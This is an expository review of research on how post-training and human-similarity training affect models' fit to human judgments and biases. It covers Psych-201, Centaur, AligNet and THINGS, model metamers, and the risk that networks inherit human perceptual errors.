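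The lottery result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that post-trained models are too rational about gambles, because the two studies made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared post-trained models with people and found large errors. Shapira and colleagues compared post-trained models with base models, without step-by-step reasoning, and found that the base models' errors were usually larger.

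### Fitting human responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison across a much wider range of behavior in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written records from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it wasn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane", which is a word. A model that fits this record well must give some probability to the mistake.

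The measure of fit was log loss, as in Chan and colleagues' simulations, but applied to people's responses instead of their wants. Post-training made the fit worse in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason, and 0.07 for training to process images. These are values of Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread of the scores, and even 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. But in Alibaba's Qwen models the effect has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models have improved.

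Post-training reduced the models' match with human answers most in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's mental shortcuts in reasoning tasks, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. The post-trained models' greater confidence doesn't fully explain the result, because confidence alone wouldn't change how often their most likely answers matched people's, and those matches became less frequent.

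Giving a model details about the participant hardly improved its fit. The researchers added an interview before each record, which covered details such as the participant's age, gender, education and any clinical diagnosis, and the fit changed by between −0.02 and 0.02. The interview made little difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

These results show that current post-training tends to reduce a model's fit to human responses. They don't show that base models hold biased beliefs, because a model can fit biased answers well while representing the correct answer. Suppose 60% of people say the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten cents and 40% say it costs five. A model that assigns these probabilities to the two answers has an average log loss of 0.67. One that gives 95% to the correct answer, five cents, and 5% to ten cents has a much worse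 loss of 1.82. The second model fits worse because it solves the puzzle instead of predicting what people will write, but both models may represent the solution equally well.

Log loss can't distinguish a model that predicts human errors from one that makes them. It also rewards a model for matching how much people's answers vary, whether or not the variation is systematic. For base models, it is unclear which answer counts as the model's own estimate, since a base model continues a textbook differently from a careless student's homework.

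A low score for a post-trained model is also ambiguous. The model may have lost its knowledge of human errors, or it may still have that knowledge but answer correctly because developers trained it to. Liu and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues explicitly asked models to predict people, and the models still did so badly, which makes the second explanation less likely. However, the models in Shapira and colleagues' experiment had to answer in a single word without first reasoning about the person.

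### Human biases in post-trained models

Some post-trained models still have human biases of their own. If predicting errors and making them always went together, post-training should reduce both. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Each model answered each question 100 times, and the researchers classified each answer as rational, the usual human error, or neither.

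One of the questions about preferences has two parts. In the first, the model has received 1,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a sure 500. In the second, it has received 2,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. In both parts, the gamble leads to a final total of 1,000 or 2,000 and the sure option leads to 1,500, but most people choose the sure option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

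The largest recent models in the study tended to answer the preference questions as people do and the belief questions correctly.

| Model | Mostly human-like on preferences (of 6) | Mostly rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Both tendencies were stronger in newer and larger models. Among the older models, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to only one of the preference questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two of the belief questions correctly.

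The researchers also tested beliefs with a forecasting task, where each value in a series depended on the one before it:

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here μ is a constant, εₜ is random noise, and ρ is the share of any deviation from the average that carries over to the next value. If ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is ten above average, the best forecast is five above average. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect unusual values to last longer than they do. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues classed as smaller models, made the same error. The larger versions, including GPT-4, made roughly correct forecasts.

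This error fits the definition of being subject to a bias well. The models saw at least 40 past values, their forecasts erred in the same direction as people's, and larger models did better with the same information. The preference questions are harder to interpret. A model that takes the sure gain and then gambles on the loss has made inconsistent choices, but it need not have a false belief about the amounts or the odds. The models may also be reciting some answers, since many texts about these famous questions report what most people choose.

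Bini and colleagues' January 2026 paper tested models from 2023 and 2024. It shows that post-training did not remove every human bias from those models, but it can't establish how common such biases are in current ones. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility made its answers modestly more rational.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that human biases persist in newer models and often get worse. But Binz and colleagues cite studies in which human-like reasoning errors disappeared as models received more post-training. They may disagree partly because the tests measure different things. Marin-Llobet and colleagues are mostly concerned with social prejudice, and they claim that post-training teaches a model to state an unbiased view while leaving its decisions biased.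 In one study they cite, several widely used models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of Standard American English who had said the same things. The same models gave positive answers when asked directly about African Americans. Marin-Llobet and colleagues are commenting on earlier experiments, some of them their own, and they describe the evidence as more uniform than it is.

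Post-trained models can therefore have some human biases and still predict people poorly. The lottery-ticket owners likewise had a bias that almost nobody foresaw. But no experiment described here used the same problems to test both whether a model has a bias and whether it predicts that bias in people. A model might make human-like choices on Bini and colleagues' questions and correctly predict people's choices on them, but mispredict people on other problems.

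### Centaur

Post-training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting people. Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller version of their collection. On experiments outside its training data, its fit to human responses improved by an average of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This is about twice the loss from training models to reason, although the uncertainty is large. The improvement suggests that the usual loss of fit comes from training models to give correct and helpful answers, not from further training in general.

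Centaur may have improved because it learned general facts about how people choose, remember and make mistakes, which would count as modeling their biases. It may also have learned habits common to many experiments, such as how often people press the same key twice. Each record contains the participant's earlier responses, so a model can use such habits to improve its predictions without understanding the task. An average over many experiments doesn't show how much each kind of learning contributed.

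The improvement also does not show how accurate Centaur's own answers are. Its training rewarded it for reproducing what people did, including their errors, and the comparison measured only how well it continued to do so. Centaur may have kept its knowledge of the correct answers and gained a better model of people, or its own answers may have shifted toward human errors, as one would expect from the argument from similar minds. The same question arises for models trained on students' misconceptions and for models playing a person who believes something false.

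One could distinguish these possibilities by giving Centaur and the model it started from new problems with known answers and known human errors, such as forecasting a series with a given ρ. Each model would make its own forecast and then predict the average human forecast. If Centaur predicted the human forecasts better than the original model did, and its own forecasts were just as accurate, it would have learned to model the error without sharing it. If its own forecasts began to overestimate ρ on the same series where people's forecasts do, learning to predict the error would have made Centaur subject to it.

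## How representational alignment works and what it rewards

Centaur learned from records of what people answered. Researchers can also use people's judgments to reorganize a network's representations, which readouts for other tasks then use. Muttenthaler and colleagues used AligNet to bring vision networks closer to human similarity judgments in this way. AligNet first fits a teacher network to human judgments. The teacher then labels millions of new picture sets, and student networks learn from those labels.

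### The odd-one-out task

The human judgments come from THINGS, a collection in which 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. For each answer, a participant picked the odd one out of three objects. Someone who picks the pineapple from a lizard, a dog and a pineapple has treated the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair. Participants don't rate similarity on a scale, so the results don't depend on how readily each person gives high ratings.

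People who see the same three objects agree on an answer only about two-thirds of the time, which limits how well any model can predict a single answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues put this ceiling at 66.67%, compared with 33.33% for guessing.

The answers cover less than half a percent of the about one billion triplets the objects can form. A single answer also doesn't show whether the choice was easy or close. The researchers therefore used a separate statistical model to estimate how divided people would be on each triplet. This model represents each object's position in a similarity space as a probability distribution, samples 50 sets of positions, and averages the choice probabilities they imply.

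### Fitting the teacher

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network that developers trained to match pictures with their captions. It turns a picture into a list x of 1,152 numbers. The researchers left the network itself unchanged and fitted an affine map to its output:

x′ = Wx + b

Here W is a square table of about 1.3 million weights, which mixes and rescales the numbers in x, and b shifts the result. The similarity of two pictures i and j is the dot product of their new representations, S(i,j) = x′ᵢ · x′ⱼ. For a triplet i, j, k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

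q(i,j) = exp(S(i,j)) / [exp(S(i,j)) + exp(S(i,k)) + exp(S(j,k))]

Training adjusts W and b to minimize

average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖W − wI‖²

In the first term, p is the estimated human probability of choosing each of the three pairs. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's probabilities and the teacher's, which is the measure Hong and colleagues used. A simpler loss based only on the participant's choice would push the teacher toward certainty even on triplets that split people evenly.

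The second term penalizes the sum of the squared differences between W and wI, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here I is the table that leaves every representation unchanged, and w is the average of the weights on W's diagonal. A map of the form wI stretches the whole space evenly, so each picture keeps the same neighbors. The penalty therefore preserves fine distinctions that the teacher already makes, such as those between breeds of dog, unless changing them would fit the human data much better.

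The map raised the teacher's accuracy at predicting human choices from 44.24% to 61.7%.

### Training the students

The researchers then applied the teacher to ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million photographs. They sorted the photographs into clusters of images that the teacher treated as similar, then made ten million triplets by drawing two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied probabilities for each triplet. No person judged these triplets, so the labels are the teacher's predictions of human judgment and include any mistakes it makes about people.

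Suppose that the teacher gives a lizard and a dog a similarity of 2, the lizard and a pineapple 1, and the dog and the pineapple 0. The student groups pictures more by texture. Its similarities come out on a larger scale, so the method divides them by a "temperature" of 100. (The temperature is AligNet's, but the similarities are invented.)

| Pair | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
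|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 0.665 | 100 | 0.245 |
| Lizard and pineapple | 1 | 0.245 | 200 | 0.665 |
| Dog and pineapple | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The student's loss on this triplet is

0.665 log(0.665/0.245) + 0.245 log(0.245/0.665) + 0.090 log(0.090/0.090) = 0.42

Training reduces this by raising the student's similarity for the lizard and the dog and lowering it for the lizard and the pineapple. Unlike the first stage, it can change every weight in the student network. The full objective is

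average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

where p now comes from the teacher and q from the student, θ* is the student's list of weights before this training, and θ is the list now. The second term penalizes large changes, so that the student keeps most of what it learned earlier.

Neither term refers to what the pictures show. Suppose people usually group a dolphin with a shark and leave out a horse, although the dolphin is more closely related to the horse. If the teacher gives the dolphin-shark pair a probability of 0.8 and the dolphin-horse pair 0.15, a student with those two figures reversed has a loss of 1.09 on the triplet. The student is right about ancestry, but the loss treats its disagreement with the teacher in the same way as the texture-based mistake about the lizard.

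The penalty on changed weights may protect accuracy indirectly, since the old weights come from training on labels, captions or unlabeled images. But the new training rewards only agreement with the teacher, so any gain in accuracy is a side effect that researchers have to measure separately.

### What changed in the students

To test how well networks agree with people, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 participants. Some triplets required broad distinctions, such as between animals and tools, and others required fine distinctions within one category. They scored each network by how often it gave the participants' majority answer.

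On broad distinctions, the networks scored between 36% and 57% before the training and between 66% and 69% after it. Individual participants matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. A network can exceed this figure because a majority vote removes much of the variation between people, and the network learned from estimates of people's average choices. Scores on fine distinctions improved less. Most networks started between 46% and 58%, and all scored between 59% and 63% after training. The best network started at 63% and stayed there.

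The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. The researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy of the three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. The teacher's probabilities in the lizard example have an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for an even split. On broad distinctions, the correlation between a network's entropy and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before alignment and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. The aligned networks were therefore more uncertain about triplets that people found hard. This doesn't show that their confidence tracks their accuracy, because these questions have no independently correct answers.

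The researchers measured accuracy on labeled tasks by freezing each network and training a simple linear readout on its representations. In one test, they trained the readout on a single labeled picture of each class and used it to classify the rest. AligNet training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten sets of pictures. On a set of pet photographs, it multiplied one network's accuracy by 2.7. Every network also improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people don't.

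These gains suggest that human similarity judgments contain knowledge that the networks lacked. But people chose the categories in these tests and are good at recognizing them, so answers that agree with people are usually correct. The tests therefore can't show whether students also learn people's errors.

AligNet also gives a lizard and a dog the same similarity score regardless of the third picture in the triplet, but people may notice different features depending on what else they are comparing. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) adjusts a network's representation of each picture to the others in the triplet. This adjustment substantially improved predictions of human choices, and adding it to AligNet-style training gave different networks very similar scores.

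### Is a more human-like network always better?

AligNet compares a network before and after changing it. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) instead compared 491 existing vision networks and found that the least human-like ones often did better than moderately human-like ones.

They had predicted this from a model of teaching. Alice sees a new object and tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the pineapple?" Bob interprets her answers using his own representations, which disagree with hers on a fraction ε of such questions. Each answer then gives him at most this much information, in bits:

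C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers he needs is proportional to 1/C. If ε is 0.1, he needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect agreement, and if it is 0.3, about 8.4 times as many. At 0.5 her answers are useless to him. But if ε is 0.9, he again needs only 1.9 times as many, because he can assume the opposite of each answer is true. Learning should therefore be easiest when ε is close to 0 or 1.

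To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how well each network's similarities matched more than 425,000 human judgments. They then trained readouts to recognize new classes from one to 80 examples each. The five most human-like networks did best, the five nearest the average did worst, and the five least human-like were in between. The three groups ranked in the same order when they had to recognize unusual pictures without further training. The table gives their average accuracy, with alignment measured by the correlation between human and network similarities.

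| Networks | ImageNet-A | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most human-like | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five nearest the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Five least human-like | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The theory may not explain the good results at the low end. Under the theory, Bob does well when he disagrees with Alice on nearly everything, but a network whose similarities were unrelated to people's would disagree with them on about half of the questions, which is the worst case. The experiment's middle group was also defined as the five networks nearest the average, whatever that average was. And the BEiT family of networks had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so its design and training may account for part of the pattern.

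Alignment is also only one of many influences on learning from one example. It predicted about 20% of the variation, and less when the new pictures showed clothing or handwritten digits instead of everyday objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that they assumed tasks that people set or can easily solve. For other tasks, such as protein folding, they think a network should match the physical laws instead of human intuitions.

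### Learning what people value

If the task is to learn what people think, human judgment is the correct standard. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether human-like representations help with that task. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including honesty and fairness. People also judged how similar the actions were.

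A simple learning program then took 1,000 turns, each time choosing one of ten actions and receiving a score close to the human rating. It estimated the score of an untried action from the scores of similar ones, so its table of similarities determined how it generalized. The researchers took these tables from 16 text-embedding models, which turn text into representations, and from four versions of GPT.

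Suppose that the program knows that stealing candy scores 20 and returning a wallet scores 90, which are 30 below and 40 above the midpoint of 50. If the two known actions are unrelated to each other, it estimates a new action by weighting each difference by similarity. Keeping a borrowed book might have a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy and 0.1 to returning a wallet. The estimate is then 50 − 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 40, or 30. With a table that compares the lengths of the descriptions, the similarities might be 0.2 and 0.7, and the estimate would be 72. (These figures are invented.)

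After learning about 25 of the actions, the program had to choose among the other 25. For nine of the ten qualities, it scored higher when its similarities were more human-like, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.63. The exception was difficulty, which probably varies more from person to person. The evidence that human-like similarities make the learning itself safer is weaker. For four qualities, including morality, programs with more human-like similarities took slightly more low-rated actions while learning.

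Wynn and colleagues also gave the program a target unrelated to human values, the number of characters in the description. They compared the table of human similarities with one based on length.

| Target | Average score, human similarities | Average score, length similarities | Low-scoring choices, human | Low-scoring choices, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80.0 | 44.1 | 38 | 594 |
| Length | 70.2 | 80.4 | 72 | 31 |

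Human similarity judgments were much better for learning morality and worse for learning length. An assistant that has to learn its user's values and also measure things accurately may need more than one way of comparing its inputs. It could use human-like similarities to model people and other information in the network to make its own estimates.

### Language models and brain data

The similarities a language model represents between items can become more human-like without training on similarity judgments. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions matched human similarity judgments better than models without this training. Instruction training moved items in the same category closer together and items in different categories farther apart.

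Binz and colleagues found that the same kind of training made models fit people's responses in psychology experiments slightly worse. The two results are compatible because a model's representations can become more human-like while its answers become less so. Sorting objects as people do doesn't require making the same mistakes they make in a reasoning puzzle.

*Aligned Machine* (2026) compared embedding models with human judgments about pictures and words and found only moderate agreement. Models that handle both pictures and text agreed with people most when comparing two pictures and least when comparing two words.

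*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models that also accept pictures to give a reason for each odd-one-out choice. The method, CogAlign, uses an earlier analysis that described the THINGS objects by 66 dimensions, such as how metallic or valuable something is. For each triplet, it removes one dimension at a time and finds the one whose removal most changes the predicted choice. Another language model turns that dimension into a written explanation, and the model in training learns to produce the explanation followed by the human choice.

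On 453,642 new triplets, the eight-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL matched people 40.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 52.3% when it reasoned first. After the training, it matched them 57.0% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 68.7%. For the largest version, the training improved on reasoning alone by less than one percentage point. Without any training, naming the relevant dimension in the prompt lowered a smaller model's score from 53.4% to 49.0%.

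The effects on other tasks were mixed. The largest model improved from 53.2% to 57.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, but fell from 87.4% to 83.9% on MMBench, a broader test of visual understanding. Nearly three-quarters of the training examples were ordinary tasks with pictures, which the researchers added to keep the models from forgetting other skills. The models used for comparison had received none of this training, so the improvement on MMMU may not come from the human judgments.

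Participants only picked a picture, and the dimension came from a later statistical analysis, so the written explanations also don't record how people decided. E and colleagues acknowledge that using a single dimension simplifies the judgment and that some explanations contain factual errors. A false statement can therefore enter the training data even when the human choice was sensible.

They also compared the models' representations with brain scans of four people who had looked at photographs and found that the match improved in each person. However, they treated all negative changes as noise and set them to nearly zero before drawing the brain maps, so the maps could not have shown a decline.

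Other researchers train on brain recordings directly. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trained speech models to predict the brain responses of several people who heard the same speech, and the models then also predicted new people's responses well. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) trained models on fMRI, which measures slow changes in blood flow, and they became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the brain, which measure much faster electrical signals. The models had apparently learned something about the brain's response to language rather than only about the scanner. *Monkey upload* applies the idea to vision by training a network to match the visual system of macaques, in the hope of making it more robust. In all three cases, the recordings are evidence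 of how a brain responds, whether or not the person or monkey understood or saw correctly.

### A good fit can come from the wrong representation

A network that predicts people's choices well after training doesn't necessarily represent objects as people do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by replacing the people with networks with known representations.

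Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks and fitted a linear map from each one to the THINGS judgments, with the same kind of penalty that AligNet uses for its teacher. They then used one of the fitted networks to simulate human answers to odd-one-out questions, adding enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people. They fitted all 20 networks to these simulated answers from scratch and checked which one predicted new answers best. If a good fit identified the underlying representation, the best predictor should have been the network that produced the answers.

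With a few thousand triplets, the network that produced the answers predicted them best less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half of the time. Even with 4.2 million triplets, nearly as many as in THINGS, it did so less than 80% of the time. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time, so the method is informative. But its mistakes were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often predicted another network's answers better than that network itself did.

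The flexibility of the map causes much of the problem. A full table of weights can bring very different representations closer to the same set of judgments, and networks that the map had changed a lot were harder to identify. A simpler map, or none, made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predicted human choices less accurately.

AligNet's teacher only has to predict what people choose, so it can produce useful labels despite this ambiguity. The ambiguity matters when someone takes a high score as evidence that a network and a person share a representation. One network might group the lizard with the dog because both are animals, and another because both have eyes. Both networks would match people's choice on this triplet, but they would disagree with each other about a potato with eyes drawn on it.

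Real comparisons are even harder, because the representation that produced the answers is in human brains, not among the candidate networks. Avitan and Golan recommend testing with pictures chosen to make the networks disagree, since randomly selected pictures often fail to distinguish them.

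## Whether a human-like representation passes on human errors

A network that learns from people's similarity judgments may also learn their mistakes. The argument that it will has four steps:

1. The training signal is human judgment.
2. Some human judgments are mistaken.
3. The system computes its own estimates from the representation that this training shaped.
4. So its estimates contain the same mistakes.

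In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) ask whether vision-language models will inherit human perceptual biases as they become more human-like. They warn that such biases could cause errors in fields like biomedicine.

The argument that a human-like representation passes on human errors is persuasive when researchers train a network directly on those errors. Xu and colleagues suggest using their measures of error alignment as an additional training loss, which would reward a network for making the same mistakes as people. The argument could fail for a network trained on people's odd-one-out answers, because those answers may contain few mistakes, other training may correct the mistakes, or a readout may still be able to recover the right answer from the representation.

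### What an odd-one-out answer can get wrong

Someone who groups a lizard with a dog and leaves out a pineapple hasn't claimed anything that could be false. A grouping can still come from a false belief, but the grouping alone doesn't show whether it did. For example, someone might group a mushroom with a fern and leave out a dog because she thinks mushrooms are plants, when fungi are in fact more closely related to animals. A biologist might make the same choice because neither a mushroom nor a fern can walk.

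Odd-one-out answers also contain little information about lengths, speeds or arrival times, where many human errors are easiest to demonstrate. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that human similarity judgments depend mostly on semantic dimensions, such as what kind of thing an object is. The image classifier it examined relied more on visual dimensions, or on mixtures of visual and semantic ones. A network could probably match people's odd-one-out answers without learning anything about the Müller-Lyer illusion.

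The greater danger may come from distinctions that people ignore. Suppose an edible species of mushroom and a poisonous one look almost the same to most people. They are right that the two look similar, and make a mistake only if they conclude that both are safe to eat. But a network trained to treat the two species as nearly identical may lose the information it needs to tell them apart.

### When a readout can recover a distinction

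Say that an encoder represents the edible species at −1 and the poisonous one at 1 on some dimension, so they are 2 units apart (all figures in this example are invented). Training on human judgments then shrinks the gap to 0.2. By itself, this loses nothing, because a readout can multiply the result by ten. More generally, an affine map x′ = Wx + b loses nothing if W has an inverse, since

W⁻¹(x′ − b) = x

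A readout that worked on x can work equally well on x′ by undoing the map first.

Noise that enters after the shrinking changes this. It might come from rounding numbers to save memory, or from random variation in later layers. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap is g, and the two species are equally common, the best possible readout has an error rate of

Φ(−g/(2σ))

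where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.5 and a gap of 2, this is Φ(−2), or about 2%. With a gap of 0.2, it is Φ(−0.2), or about 42%, which is little better than tossing a coin. Multiplying by ten no longer helps, because it multiplies the noise too. If the same noise had entered before the shrinking, the shrinking would have reduced it along with the gap, and the error rate would have stayed at 2%.

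People who think both species are safe never call an edible mushroom poisonous. A readout that is wrong 42% of the time often does, so it isn't yet making the human error. But if only one mushroom in ten is poisonous, the readout with the fewest errors needs stronger evidence before it calls a mushroom poisonous. With a gap of 2, it misses about 7% of the poisonous ones. With a gap of 0.2, it misses practically all of them and calls every mushroom edible, just as people do. The network is now subject to the human error, because the original picture contained enough information to do better. Developers could make the readout more cautious, but to catch 93% of the poisonous mushrooms again, it would have to reject about 85% of the edible ones.

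Some readouts make errors when the gap is small, even without noise. Suppose differences in lighting can move a picture by up to one unit on another dimension. A readout trained on thousands of labeled pictures can learn to ignore lighting and amplify the gap. A readout that has only one labeled picture of each species, and gives a new picture the label of the closer one, can't do this. It is always correct when the species are 2 units apart, but when they are 0.2 apart, its answer often depends on the lighting.

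Real networks can compute a feature that barely affects how similar their representations of different inputs are. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one requiring a simple rule and the other a complicated one. It answered both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the answers, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for only about 5%. When the researchers compared similarities, this network looked much like one that had learned only the simple rule. A network can therefore look human-like and still keep a distinction that people ignore, and its similarity score may hardly change if it loses that distinction.

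Other training can also protect the distinction. Suppose that developers train the encoder to minimize the error rate on mushrooms plus a penalty for departing from human similarity:

Φ(−g) + μ(g − 0.2)²

The first term is the error rate from before with σ = 0.5, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Raising μ from 0.1 to 1 shrinks the best gap from about 1.2 to about 0.4 and raises the error rate from 12% to 35%. Measuring the error rate requires labeled mushrooms. AligNet's alignment stage has no labeled task, so only its penalty on changing the student's weights opposes the shrinking.

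### Distinctions that networks lose on their own

The encoder in the mushroom example starts with a distinction that people lack, but networks also lack many distinctions that people make. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found such cases by constructing model metamers, which are inputs that a network represents in nearly the same way as a natural picture or sound.

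Each metamer was made by recording the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusting random noise until it produced almost the same activations. If each stage receives its input only from the stage before, no later stage can recover a difference that an earlier stage has removed. The network therefore gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten standard vision networks into 16 categories. People did worse on metamers from later stages. For the last stages, they were close to chance, and many of the pictures looked like noise. The results were similar for networks trained without labels, and for two speech networks whose metamers people tried to recognize as words.

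These networks' final stages respond in almost the same way to a photograph and to a pattern that looks meaningless to people. Making a representation more human-like could therefore remove errors as well as add them. Feather and colleagues found that the metamers became easier for people to recognize after adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly alter pictures to mislead a network and train it to give the original labels anyway. Metamers from late stages were still harder to recognize than natural pictures.

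Most of the lost distinctions were specific to one network. Like people, other networks usually couldn't recognize metamers from a standard network's late layers, and the metamers they did recognize were mostly the ones people recognized. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers made to match several networks at once could be recognizable even when they came from late layers.

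A network can also match people's similarity judgments without distinguishing the same things they do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that networks' final layers matched people's odd-one-out judgments best. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, though, people had the most trouble recognizing the metamers from the final stages.

The metamer test detects differences that people notice but a network loses. To detect inherited errors, researchers would need to look for differences that people miss and that a network loses after human-like training. Feather and colleagues point out that a network could pass their test by copying its input. Such a network would lose no distinctions, so it would have none of people's blind spots.

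### Pictures that mislead both networks and people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a large set of pictures that mislead networks and people in the same way. They used several versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and the others with adversarial training. For each version, they searched for small changes to a photograph that would change the network's answer. They then showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it was.

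Changes designed with the standard network had almost no effect on people, but equally small changes designed with an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. These changes were still much smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, such as turning a dog into a bird, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

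The researchers designed the changes without using data on how people responded to them, so in effect they predicted people's answers from the network's own. This is like the robot that correctly predicts that a woman will misjudge a gap because it misjudges the gap itself.

However, the result doesn't show that the network learned these errors from people's mistakes. Adversarial training uses altered pictures with their original labels, so the network learns to resist the changes. It apparently came to share some human errors because it had stopped making many errors that people don't make. The standard network was far easier to mislead, usually with changes that people would not notice. Even the adversarially trained network was easier to mislead than people were. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often.

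Also, these answers may not all be errors. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the category of the original photograph. But if someone alters a photograph of a dog until most people see a bird, it may have become a picture of a bird. "Bird" is clearly wrong only if the question is which animal was photographed.

Current models also differ in how many human errors they share, and their accuracy predicts this poorly. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on 80 object silhouettes that ten people had also tried to name. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency between people. The other 30 had a median error consistency of 78% of the human level. SigLIP, from the same family as AligNet's teacher, was more accurate than people and shared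 few of their errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and shared nearly as many errors with them as they did with each other.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that no model comes close to human levels of agreement when the pictures are distorted. The two studies used different pictures, and 80 silhouettes is far fewer than the 1,000 pictures that Klein and colleagues recommend for measuring error consistency. Some silhouettes may also contain too little information for anyone to name the object, in which case the shared errors come from that lack of information. Because both studies compared finished models, they can't show what human-like training would have changed.

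### Three places to put the human-likeness

Developers can limit the risk of inheriting errors by choosing which part of a system to make human-like. For example, they can leave the encoder unchanged and fit a separate map to its output, as AligNet does with its teacher. In the mushroom example, the system identifies species from the original representation, where the gap is 2 and the error rate is 2%. It uses the mapped representation, where the gap is 0.2, to predict that people will confuse the two species. The system can model this confusion without being subject to it, as long as its own estimates never use the mapped representation.

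Because of this separation, the system's own estimates gain nothing from human knowledge. If the encoder groups lizards with plants, a readout that learns "animal" from one lizard will still make mistakes. The map also can't restore information the encoder has lost. If the encoder represents a photograph and a noise pattern identically, the map will too, and the system will wrongly predict that people can't tell them apart.

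A second option is to add a small module inside the encoder that developers can switch off. In a common design, a layer that used to compute Wx computes

Wx + sBAx

where A reduces the input to a few numbers, B expands them again, and s is a switch. If W is as large as the map on AligNet's teacher, with its 1.3 million weights, and A reduces the input to eight numbers, A and B together have only 18,432. Developers train A and B on human judgments and leave W alone. With s = 1, the system uses the human-like representation to predict people, and with s = 0, it uses exactly the original encoder for its own estimates. Because the module acts before the final layers, it can also preserve details that those layers would otherwise lose.

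A system with this design can model a bias without sharing it, but it has to process each picture twice and use the right setting each time. If a robot leaves the module on while choosing mushrooms for dinner, it may make the human mistake. Switching the module off later doesn't correct what the robot has already recorded, such as a note that the basket is safe. As with a separate map, the system's own estimates don't benefit from human knowledge while the module is off. None of the alignment studies described here has tested this design.

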